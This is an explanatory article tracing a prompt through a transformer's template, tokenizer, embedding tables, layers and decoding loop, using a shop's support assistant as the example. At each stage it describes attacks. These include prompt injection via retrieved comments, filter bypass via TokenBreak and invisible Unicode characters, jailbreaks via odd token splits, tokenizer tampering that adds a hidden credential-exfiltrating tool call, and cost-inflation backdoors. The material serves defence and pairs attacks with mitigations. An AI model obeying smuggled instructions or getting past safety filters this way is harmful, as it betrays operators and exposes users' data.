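# How a transformer language model turns a prompt into a reply, and what can be attacked at each stage

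## The path from prompt to reply

A transformer language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software picks one piece, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the computation again. A one-paragraph reply may take several hundred rounds. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and most chatbots now use a variant in which each position in the text draws only on what came before it.

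Ordinary software does much of the work around the network. It formats the conversation, splits it into pieces, converts the pieces into numbers and finally converts numbers back into words. Things can go wrong at every stage, and an attack on one stage may be undetectable at another. For example, a filter that inspects text will not detect a changed number in a model file.

### A support assistant

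For example, a shop that sells kitchen appliances might run a support assistant on its website. A customer types, "Can I return a kettle after 30 days?" The shop's software searches its help pages, finds the one on returns, and gives it to the model together with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The help page has customer comments at the bottom, and the software copies those along with the policy.

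The assistant uses Qwen3.8-27B, a model made by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-27B*, a page of test records for the model, lists 27,781,427,952 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a developer sets by training. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, and the shop runs its own copy on its own server. Alibaba released it on 14 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026). The model also accepts images and video, though the kettle question needs neither.

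The assistant can only answer questions. It cannot issue refunds or change an order. This limit matters because, as Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the shop let its assistant pay out refunds, every fault described below would do more harm, although the computation would stay the same.

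### From messages to token IDs

The shop's software begins with a list of messages, each labeled with its role. A system message holds the shop's instructions, and a user message holds the help page and the question. The chat template, a rule that comes with the model, joins the messages into one text and wraps each in control tokens, which are reserved markers that show where a turn starts and who is speaking. It then opens the assistant's turn, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. The shop's rules, the customer's question and the strangers' comments all reach the network in a single sequence, with no separate channel for instructions.

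A tokenizer then cuts this text into tokens, the units the model handles, and replaces each with its token ID, which is its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds longer pieces by merging neighbouring ones under learned rules. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4.4 bytes of English web text per token with this tokenizer. At that rate, a help page of 4,400 characters becomes roughly 1,000 tokens and the whole prompt perhaps 1,100, well within the 262,144 tokens the model natively accepts.

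The sample code that Qwen publishes with the model applies the template and returns the token IDs in a single call. A developer who copies that code sees the assembled text only if they ask for it.

### From token IDs to vectors

A token ID is only a label. Token 5,000 need not resemble token 5,001 in meaning or spelling, so arithmetic on the IDs would be useless. The model therefore replaces each ID with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen3.8-27B. It copies the vector from the input table (E_in), which has one row per token, so token 5,000 gets the vector in row 5,000. The 1,100 tokens of the shop's prompt become about 5.6 million numbers.

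The lookup does not depend on context. The token for "return" gets the same row in a question about kettles as in a line of code, and only later computation distinguishes the two uses. A row is therefore an attractive target, because changing it affects every prompt that contains the token.

E_in has 248,320 rows in this model. They contain about 1.27 billion numbers, a little under 5% of all the parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that the tokenizer uses only 248,077 of the rows. The other 243 are padding that brings the table up to a convenient size, and no text maps to them.

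### Through the layers

The vectors next pass through 64 layers. Each layer is a block of computation with its own parameters that updates the vector at each position. In a standard transformer layer, attention first gathers information for each position from that position and earlier ones, giving each a share between 0 and 1. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The layer adds both results to the running vector at that position, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the prompt, where the answer will start, can carry information about the kettle, the 30 days and the relevant line of the policy.

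Unlike a standard transformer, Qwen3.8-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to Qwen's description. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which carries forward a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing each position with every earlier one. Three of these layers come before each full-attention layer. Results about attention from a model that uses it in every layer therefore need to be retested on Qwen3.8-27B before anyone applies them to it.

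The numbers in the tables and layers come from training. The developer starts with more or less random parameters and runs the model on a very large body of text. At each position, a training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Alibaba has not disclosed how much text went into Qwen3.8, but Zhang and colleagues cite 36 trillion tokens for the earlier Qwen3. Further training turns a model that continues any text into one that answers questions.

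Training affects security in two ways. If a token hardly ever occurs in the training text, its row in E_in gets little useful adjustment, and the token can later make the model behave strangely. The parameters also stay fixed once training ends, so nothing the customer types about kettles changes them. A manipulated conversation therefore does not affect the next one unless the shop's software saves some of the text and feeds it back to the model.

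### From vectors to scores

To choose the next token, the model needs only the vector at the last position. It rescales this vector and compares it with every row of a second table, the output table E_out, which also has one row per vocabulary entry. The comparison is a dot product, in which the model multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the token's logit, a raw score that may be positive or negative. For the kettle question, the model computes 248,320 logits in each round, one for every row.

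A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of entry $i$ and $V$ is the number of entries, the probability of that entry is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three entries and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last logit rises from 0 to 3, its probability rises to 0.67 and the other two fall to 0.24 and 0.09, although their logits have not changed. An attacker can therefore suppress an answer by raising a rival's logit, without changing the answer's own. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Attention uses the same function to turn its scores into weights.

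E_in and E_out have the same shape, and some models use a single table for both, an arrangement called tied tables. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B does this and saves about 636 million parameters, a sizeable fraction for a model with 4 billion. Qwen3.8-27B keeps two separate tables, which is also the default in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, the documentation for the architecture on which Qwen3.8 builds. An attacker who edits a row of a tied table changes both how the model represents that token as input and how readily it produces the token as output. With separate tables, an attacker can change one without changing the other.

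### From scores to text, and round again

Decoding software now picks one token, either by taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose it picks "Yes". The software appends that token's ID to the sequence, copies its row out of E_in and sends the new vector through the 64 layers to produce logits for the token after "Yes". The server keeps the attention data for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so the attention layers don't have to recompute it. This repeats until the software picks a control token that closes the assistant's turn or the reply reaches a length limit. The tokenizer then converts the new IDs back into text for the customer.

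By default, Qwen3.8-27B writes out reasoning before it answers. The same loop generates this reasoning token by token, and the reasoning stays in the sequence while the model writes the reply. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later token, even if the shop's website shows the customer only the last sentence.

Because of the loop, longer replies also cost more to produce. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes text that an attacker adds to an ordinary question to make the reply as long as possible, which raises the operator's bill and slows the service for everyone else. Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on hard tasks. A shop that kept that setting for questions about kettles would allow such an attacker to trigger very long replies.

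### Who can reach what

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The support assistant has many such points, and different people can reach different ones.

Researchers have classified these attackers in several ways. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev's slides list the capabilities as control over the training data, the model or the source code, and the ability to send queries. Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven kinds of attacker. Four broader positions, based on what each attacker can access, are enough for following a single prompt through the system.

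A text attacker can write words that end up in the prompt. The customer can do this, and so can a stranger who leaves a comment under the help page for the search tool to pick up. Their words pass through every stage, but always enter through the shop's own template and tokenizer. These attackers cannot edit a table or give the model an arbitrary vector, and can only choose among the vectors that text can produce.

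A file attacker alters the model's files before the shop loads them. Those files include the tokenizer, the chat template and both tables as well as the layers, so this attacker can reach nearly everything, but only in advance and without seeing the kettle question. They have to plant a change that will work on prompts they can only guess at. They have many opportunities, because other people have made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen models, by 凤凰网科技's count, and a shop that downloads one is trusting whoever made it. Someone who poisons the training data acts earlier and falls outside the four positions, although the shop would receive the damage in the same form, as a file with bad numbers in it.

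The server attacker changes the serving software or its memory while the model runs. According to Hugging Face's documentation, code that calls the model can skip the lookup in E_in and pass in vectors directly, and can also supply the stored attention data for earlier tokens. A server attacker can therefore do both, which no customer can do through a chat box. This attacker can reach almost everything on the path, though a change made only in memory disappears when the shop restarts the server.

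People do try for this kind of access. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports on a honeypot, a decoy built to look like an exposed model server. Intruders tried to make it download unknown models from outside, and they created models under legitimate names. One of these models had its system prompt changed so that it would ask users for money. Attempts against a decoy do not show how often such attacks succeed on real servers.

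An observer watches without changing anything. They might see the replies, the time between tokens, or the scores if the service publishes them. The observer could be another customer of a shared server or someone listening on the network.

One person can hold more than one position. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) treats an attacker's entry point and their knowledge of the model as separate dimensions. For example, a text attacker can download the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and study every parameter at home, but still have only a chat box when attacking the shop.

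The table below is a rough map of the path. "Text" in the fourth column means influence through wording alone.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who can reach it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Messages and the retrieved document | One text with control tokens | Text, file, server | Text imitates a boundary between speakers |
| Tokenizer | The assembled text | Token IDs | Text, file, server | Unusual splits get past filters; an altered file changes what the model receives |
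| Input table E_in | Token IDs | One vector per token | Text, file, server | Rare tokens have poor vectors; an attacker replaces good ones |
| Layers | Vectors | Updated vectors | Text, file, server; observer through timing | Attention goes to the wrong passage; a trigger sets off hidden behaviour |
| Output table E_out and softmax | The last position's vector | 248,320 logits, then probabilities | Text, file, server; observer if the service publishes scores | Tampering favours certain tokens; scores give away information |
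| Choice of token | Probabilities | One token ID | Text, file, server | Poor settings or tampering produce bad choices |
| Loop | The chosen token ID | A longer sequence | Text, server; observer through timing | Errors build up; replies run on and costs rise |
| Conversion to text | The reply's token IDs | The words on screen | File, server; observer reads the result | An altered tokenizer changes the words |

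Suppose the assistant starts telling customers that the shop refunds any kettle at any time. If a single comment under the help page can cause this, any stranger can do it. Causing it by altering the weights requires getting a bad file onto the shop's server, and comparing that file with the publisher's original would reveal the change. An attacker who already controls the server could write the false reply directly, so manipulating the model's vectors from there matters mainly when it is harder to notice than plain tampering.

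## Splitting text into tokens

The tokenizer turns the assembled prompt, a string of characters, into token IDs in four steps. It normalises the characters, cuts the text into rough pieces, merges characters within each piece into tokens, and looks up each token's ID. These steps follow fixed rules and don't involve the neural network, so a developer can rerun them and get the same IDs.

### Normalisation and pre-splitting

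Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways to write text that looks the same. The "é" in "café" can be one character, or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, the first takes two bytes and the second takes three. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form. The form called NFC joins letters and accents into single characters where it can. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, such as the full-width Latin letters in East Asian typesetting, with ordinary characters. Tokenizers differ in which form they apply, and some apply none.

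The tokenizer then splits the text using a fixed pattern, usually at spaces, punctuation and digits. The kettle question becomes pieces such as "Can", " return", " kettle" and "?", with each space attached to the word after it. Later merges happen only inside a piece, so the vocabulary doesn't fill up with sequences that span two words.

This pattern can affect how well a model works. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses one that groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0, and the groups don't line up with the thousands. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped the digits from the right instead. The model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining.

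### Byte-pair encoding

Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding (BPE) in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words into parts. Translation models of the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word outside it. A model that works with parts of words can assemble new ones.

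Training a BPE tokenizer starts with a body of text split into single characters or bytes, which form the first entries in the vocabulary. The training program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs and merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the text. It adds the new token to the vocabulary and records the merge as a rule. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

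For example, suppose the text contains "low" 5 times, "lower" twice, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. At first every letter is a token. The pair "e s" occurs 9 times, 6 of them in "newest" and 3 in "widest". The pair "s t" also occurs 9 times, and "w e" comes next with 8. Here the program breaks the tie by choosing the pair that appears first in the text, so it merges "e s".

| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
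|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | low, low e r, ne w est, w i d est |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | low, low e r, new est, w i d est |

Each merge changes the counts of the pairs around it. The first merge reduces the count of "w e" from 8 to 2, because the second "e" in "newest" is now part of "es". After six merges, the text takes 35 tokens instead of 79. The vocabulary has 16 entries: ten letters with IDs 0 to 9, then es, est, lo, low, ne and new with IDs 10 to 15. "es" no longer appears on its own in the text, and leftover fragments like it are one source of glitch tokens.

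To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "lowest" is not in the training text, and the first four rules change it as follows:

l o w e s t → l o w es t → l o w est → lo w est → low est

The last two rules have nothing to merge. The lookup then gives the IDs 13 and 11, and the model can use what it has learned about "low" and "est" from other words.

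The order of the rules affects how a word is split. The word "nest" becomes "n" and "est" because the rule that joins "e" and "s" comes before the one that joins "n" and "e". A tokenizer that had the same 16 entries but always took the longest piece from the left would produce "ne", "s" and "t".

### Choosing a vocabulary

A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, so the model needs fewer rounds to write a reply and can fit more text into its context. But each entry adds a row to both E_in and E_out, and the later merges produce tokens that the model seldom sees in training. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives 30,000 to 300,000 entries as the usual range.

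As a vocabulary grows, each added entry reduces the number of tokens by less. Llama 3's tokenizer has 128,000 entries and averages 4.57 bytes of English per token. When Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues disabled 90% of those entries in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), the average fell only to 3.71 bytes, so the same text took about 23% more tokens. They also trained 1,308 models to find the best average token length, which differed from the length BPE produces and fell as training compute increased.

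Comparisons like these depend on how researchers score the models. Most use bits per byte, which divides a model's total prediction error by the number of bytes in the text, and many treat it as neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it is not. An untrained model gives all $V$ entries in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so every token costs $\log_2 V$ bits, and the score is

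$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

The score is about 3.7 with Llama 3's figures and 8 with a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, although neither model has learned anything. Among 85 trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, the score correlated only weakly with results on four benchmarks.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also weaken the support for a formula that Tao and colleagues proposed in 2024 for matching vocabulary size to model size. Tao and colleagues used a different measure of error and justified it by its correlation of 0.989 with bits per byte. That correlation fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed a confounding factor. The head start for some vocabularies matters less for the results of Limisiewicz and colleagues, because 988 of their models predict single bytes however long their internal segments are.

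The developer must also choose the units from which merging starts. The toy vocabulary starts from characters and cannot encode "kettle", because its training text has no "k". Older systems replaced such input with a general "unknown" token and lost the information. UTF-8 can write all of Unicode's more than 150,000 characters using at most 256 byte values. A tokenizer that starts from bytes, as Qwen's does, can therefore encode any text, although a rare character may take three or four tokens.

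Unigram is an alternative to BPE. It starts with a large set of candidate pieces, estimates a probability for each, and removes the ones that contribute least to explaining the training text. To encode a word, it usually picks the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. For "lowest", if "low" and "est" each had a probability of 0.05, that split would score 0.0025, far more than six separate letters at 0.08 each. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) credits BPE with simplicity and speed, and describes Unigram as more flexible and often closer to real word structure, especially in languages with complex word forms, though Unigram takes more computation.

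### Models that read bytes

A model can also skip merging and read one byte at a time. This gives it the spelling of every word and removes the need for a learned vocabulary, but the model has to process about four times as many positions. Some designs reduce this extra work by grouping bytes into patches inside the network. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such models had overtaken token-based ones in a 2024 experiment that used 10^22 training operations. Aleph Alpha's *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B* describes a related design, with byte-level parts around a core that works on words.

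Even so, in December 2025 Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still used subword tokens. They suggested that byte models trained from scratch could not keep up with the rapid improvement in data and training methods for subword models. They instead converted an existing model, Olmo 3 7B, into a byte model with patches, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted model was much better than the original at spelling tasks and remained competitive on standard benchmarks.

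Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) went further in *One Byte, One Token* and converted Qwen3.8-27B, the shop's model, to read single bytes without any patches. They cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the layers' design and continued training for 178.6 hours on eight high-end GPUs. The new model had no detectable loss on four tests, including university-level questions and programming, but lost 4 to 6 points on three others. Its score on CUTE, a test of spelling and word manipulation, rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. However, it writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed and takes 6.5 times as long to read a 64,000-byte prompt.

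The choice between bytes and subwords depends on whether parameters or training computation is scarcer. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and subword models from scratch. Byte models made better predictions at the same number of parameters, while subword models did better at the same amount of training computation. On CUTE, byte models of five sizes scored over 99%, against 70% to 81% for subword models. The byte models also had two training aids that the subword models lacked, so reading bytes may not explain the whole difference.

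A byte model would protect the shop from attacks that exploit the different ways a string can be split into tokens, because a given string has only one sequence of bytes. It would not protect against invisible characters, because their bytes still reach the model. Alqahtani and colleagues argue that reading bytes shifts the problem of tokenizer design to the network, which must then learn where words and their parts begin.

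### One text, many token sequences

With a subword vocabulary, different token sequences can decode to the same text. In the toy vocabulary, "low" can be one token, "lo" and "w", or three letters. The ending "est" can also be split in three ways, so "lowest" has nine possible token sequences, and a text with ten such words has about 3.5 billion. For a given text, the tokenizer always produces the same sequence, called the canonical tokenisation, and models are normally trained only on that one.

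A text attacker cannot choose among these sequences, because the shop's own tokenizer splits the text, but a server attacker can, as can anyone using a service that accepts token IDs instead of text. Unusual splits also arise by accident. Developers sometimes prune or replace a tokenizer after training, and the model then receives familiar words in unfamiliar pieces (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*).

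Models can keep most of their performance when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models randomly split versions of 20 benchmarks, nearly all in English. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0% respectively. Finer splits sometimes improved performance. Llama's accuracy at identifying what a piece of code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9% with single characters.

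This tolerance comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Base models, which have not gone through it, responded to character-level prompts with garbled text. When Zheng and colleagues removed the markers between instruction and response from the tuning data, the tolerance disappeared. They also found that base and tuned models could both repeat an oddly split word correctly, but could not reliably tell it from a misspelled one. They think a base model continues the apparent typos, while a tuned model treats the prompt as someone else's message and answers in normal prose.

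The results are worse outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, scores fell by an average of 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, relative to each model's normal score. Most of the loss remained when they used only random splits of about the same length as the canonical split, so longer input cannot be the main cause.

Random splits are also a poor guide to what an attacker could do by picking the most damaging one. Geh and colleagues (2025) searched for such splits and found some that led models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, even though the text was unchanged.

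### Random splits as a defence

One possible defence is to train the model on many different splits. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-1b with multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on canonical tokens only and others on random splits, using 10,000 examples with ten random versions of each.

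The copy of the model trained on normal tokens answered 94.0% of questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the test questions were split at random. Training on random splits removed this drop and left accuracy on normal tokens about the same. When an attacker searched for the worst split, the copy trained on normal tokens scored 6.1% and the best-protected copy scored 69.6%. The defence does not make the model more expensive to run.

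Drawing evenly from all splits with a given number of cuts protected the model better against the deliberate attack than an existing method, which repeatedly breaks a token into two smaller ones. The existing method cannot produce every split. For example, it can never split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

These gains may not carry over to ordinary use. Questions about letters depend on token boundaries more than most tasks do, and the study did not test free-form replies. Ghosh and Jyothi got a much weaker result when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions with varied splits and tested it in many languages. In their best setup, accuracy on randomly split questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on normal tokens rose too, so the relative gap stayed about the same (8.5% before and 8.6% after). Training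 on 30 identical copies of each question gave most of the improvement. A shop that fine-tunes its assistant could try random splits with little extra effort, but should measure the effect on its own questions and in its customers' languages.

### When a filter and the model disagree

Many services run a safety classifier, often a smaller model, that checks text before the main model receives it. The classifier may have its own tokenizer and normalisation. If it splits text differently from the main model, it can miss content that the main model processes correctly.

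TokenBreak, an attack from 2025, relies on this difference. The attacker adds a letter to the front of a word that would alert the classifier, and the classifier's tokenizer then cuts the word into unrelated fragments (Yeung, 2026, *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*). With the toy vocabulary, for example, a tokenizer that takes the longest piece from the left keeps "est" whole but splits "nest" into "ne", "s" and "t". WordPiece tokenizers, common in older classifiers, work this way. BPE classifiers are also vulnerable if the added letter causes a different merge.

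The main model usually still follows the text, much as it copes with a typo. A stranger could use this to get an instruction past the filter in a comment under the shop's help page. Yeung demonstrates the attack with one example and gives no success rate, so it is hard to say how often it would work against a particular classifier.

The shop could test its classifier on misspelled versions of text it should block, and retrain it on the ones it misses. It could also choose a classifier built on the same model family as the assistant, so both receive the same tokens, although they might still interpret them differently. A classifier with a Unigram tokenizer may also resist misspellings better, because the tokenizer compares the probabilities of whole splits and can still separate a familiar word from a stray letter.

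Invisible characters can give the model text that people can't see. Unicode includes characters that most software does not display, such as tag characters, which mirror the ordinary alphabet, and variation selectors, which change how a neighbouring symbol looks. An attacker can write a whole instruction in these characters. A shop employee who reviews the comment sees a harmless sentence, but the tokenizer breaks each hidden character into bytes, and some models can read the result. Yeung shows this working on DeepSeek's chat service.

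Earlier attacks used such characters to destroy information instead. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) inserted invisible characters and swapped letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. These characters were outside the fact-checking models' vocabulary, so key names and verbs turned into unknown or wrong tokens. Tokenizers that start from bytes fixed that loss, but also let hidden text reach the model intact.

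Yeung recommends normalising Unicode and inspecting both the raw text and the tokens. Normalisation alone is not enough, because NFC and NFKC leave tag characters and variation selectors in place, and neither turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". The shop needs a separate filter that removes invisible characters or rejects text that contains them. The filter needs exceptions, since Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible joining characters, and some flag emoji contain tag characters.

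A token count that is high for the amount of visible text is another warning sign. DeepSeek's tokenizer uses three or four tokens for each hidden character, so a hidden 60-character instruction adds 180 to 240 tokens to a comment that may look only a few words long.

### Checking this stage

The shop should normalise each incoming text once, before any component examines it, and pass the same result to the classifier and the assistant. If the filter runs before NFKC, a banned word in full-width letters can pass the filter and then turn into ordinary letters. The shop should also keep the original text, because normalisation may erase evidence of what the attacker did.

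The log should contain the exact token IDs that the model received and the tokenizer version. The visible text is not enough, because many ID sequences decode to the same string. A developer can test a logged prompt by decoding its IDs and re-encoding the text. If the new IDs differ from the logged ones, either the model received a non-canonical sequence or the tokenizer has changed since the prompt was logged. An altered tokenizer file can pass this test if the developer uses it for both steps, so the comparison needs a trusted copy.

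In the last part of the check, a developer can run the same set of ordinary and deliberately awkward messages through both tokenizers and compare the pieces by their position in the string. The set should include misspellings, accents in both forms, look-alike letters and invisible characters, in every language the shop serves. The developer should first investigate cases where a small edit changes the classifier's verdict but not the assistant's answer.

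## What a tokenizer file can change or reveal

The shop's tokenizer is a text file that came with the model, called tokenizer.json in the Hugging Face format. It contains the normalisation rules, the splitting pattern, the BPE merge rules, the control-token entries and the vocabulary. Anyone who can edit this file can change what the assistant receives and what it appears to write, without modifying any of the model's 27 billion parameters.

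Software uses the tokenizer file to encode the prompt into token IDs and to decode the reply back into text. The model has learned a fixed meaning for each ID, so editing the file can make the words people see differ from the words the model processes.

### Changing what the model receives

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates the effect of editing a tokenizer file on BERT, an older language model from Google. BERT's tokenizer normally gives "deny" the ID 9772. NVIDIA's security testers changed this to 3499, the ID for "allow". When they entered "deny all unauthorized users", the model received the IDs for "allow all unauthorized users", even though its weights were unchanged.

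After this edit, two words share the ID 3499 and no word has 9772. The usual loading software accepts such a file because it doesn't check that every string has its own ID. The duplicate can still be detected, since 3499 can decode to only one of the two words. An attacker can avoid creating a duplicate by swapping two IDs instead.

For example, suppose the shop accepts returns for 60 days and its tokenizer gives each digit its own token. An attacker swaps the IDs of "3" and "9". When a customer asks about returning a kettle after 30 days, the model receives "90 days". It answers that 90 days is too late, and the same swap turns this into "30 days is too late" when the output is decoded. In a log of the visible text, the model seems bad at arithmetic.

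Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such swaps on small models in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*. In three models that judge whether a review is positive, they swapped words such as "good" and "great" with words of roughly opposite meaning. The attack succeeded on 78% to 87% of the sentences containing those words, and performance on ordinary text barely fell. It succeeded every time against models that pick out names, but that result is less impressive because the chosen names no longer reached the model.

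### Changing what comes out

An attacker can also leave the input alone and change the string that a token ID decodes to. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) tried this for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, on Microsoft's Phi-4. The model could use tools by writing structured requests that other software carried out.

Divyanshu changed the output string of one token that occurs in every tool call. The model still chose the same IDs, but the decoded text now had a second call after each legitimate one. In the demonstration, that extra call sent passwords and access keys to an outside server. The server's response included an instruction not to mention the extra call, and the user's original request finished normally. Other single edits redirected web addresses through an attacker's server and turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file.

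The article gives no success rate, but decoding is a lookup, so the substitution happens whenever the model picks the altered token. Whether it does harm depends on what the receiving software will execute. The shop's assistant has no tools, but an altered web address in a reply could send customers to a fake payment page.

The edit also survives fine-tuning, which normally reuses the vocabulary. It works in three common model formats, including GGUF, which stores the vocabulary inside the model file.

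Altered normalisation rules can have a similar effect. Verma and Zhang (2025), in *When Tokenizers Drift*, demonstrated this for the security company Trend Micro with a store's support chatbot. Their altered rules turned an innocent exchange into a command, which the software behind the chatbot ran, downloading a harmless test file. The demonstration depended on the software executing any reply that looked like a command, which is a serious flaw even with a clean tokenizer.

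### Making the same text cost more

If an attacker removes common merge rules, words break into more tokens. Verma and Zhang tested this on five small models from the GPT-2 era, using short texts in English, Hindi and Chinese. Tokens per character rose by 100% to 128%. Tokenisation time, measured near the slow end of the range, rose by 8% to 40%. A window of 4,000 tokens held about 5,900 characters of English instead of 12,500.

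Based on the GPT-2 figures and an assumed price of $8 per million tokens, 1,000 requests of 1,500 characters would cost $8.17 instead of $3.85. This projection doesn't fit a hosted service well, because the provider normally counts tokens with its own tokenizer. An organization that runs its own model would use more computing time instead of paying for more tokens.

The article also reports larger percentage increases for Chinese and Hindi than for English, but its figures show this only for Chinese, and by a small margin. Tokens per character rose by 114% in Chinese, 112% in English and 75% in Hindi. Hindi did have the largest absolute increase, from 0.88 to 1.53 tokens per character. The test set was small, and although Verma and Zhang write that the models kept answering normally, they give no measurements of answer quality.

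Altered merge rules lengthen only the input, because the model chooses its output tokens itself. An attacker can lengthen the output by changing the weights and leaving the tokenizer file unchanged. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a client and secretly trains it to write ordinary words in small fragments. The reply looks normal but takes more rounds to generate.

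The first attempt split text into the smallest possible fragments. Llama-3.1-8B then used 4.1 times as many tokens, but its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.9% to 72.4%, which a client would probably notice. A later version trained each model on its own replies, which were split less finely and along the tokenizer's existing merges. Across four models, this multiplied output tokens by 2.0 to 2.5 on average, with only a small loss of accuracy.

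Checking the tokenizer file would not detect this. The shop can detect it by re-encoding each reply with a clean tokenizer and comparing the token count with the number of tokens the model generated. The two counts should be nearly equal.

### What a vocabulary reveals about its source text

A vocabulary also contains information about the text a developer used to build it. The toy vocabulary includes "ne" and "new" only because "newest" occurred six times. Without that word, the six merges would have produced "lo", "low", "wi", "wid", "wide" and "wides".

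A membership test tries to find out whether a given collection, such as one website, was part of the source text. Copyright holders and people worried about their private data may want to know. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how they are billed. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced membership tests for tokenizers in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. They point out that OpenAI's vocabulary contains a token that comes from a Reddit user's data.

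Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens provide most of the evidence. In their simplified model, a string enters the vocabulary if it occurs at least $\theta$ times in the source text. Suppose it occurs $f$ times on the website in question and $B$ times everywhere else. The website then decides whether the string becomes a token only if

$$\theta - f \le B < \theta$$

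Suppose a string becomes a token if it occurs at least 1,000 times in the tokenizer's training text. If a forum member's nickname occurs 400 times in the forum and 700 times elsewhere, it becomes a token only if the training text included the forum. The word "return" occurs millions of times elsewhere and becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary is no evidence about the forum. Real BPE is more complicated because each merge changes later counts and strings compete for a limited number of places in the vocabulary.

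To test the idea, Jain and colleagues used Tong and colleagues' benchmark of 4,133 websites from a public collection of English web pages. They trained target tokenizers on half of the sites and then tried to identify those sites. They also trained up to 20 "shadow" tokenizers on other random halves. A token counts as rare if few of the shadow vocabularies contain it.

For each site, the test splits the site's text with the target tokenizer and measures what share of the tokens are rare. It then compares this share with the share from shadow tokenizers trained without the site. An unusually high share suggests the site helped create those tokens. The final score also includes two related measures of rarity.

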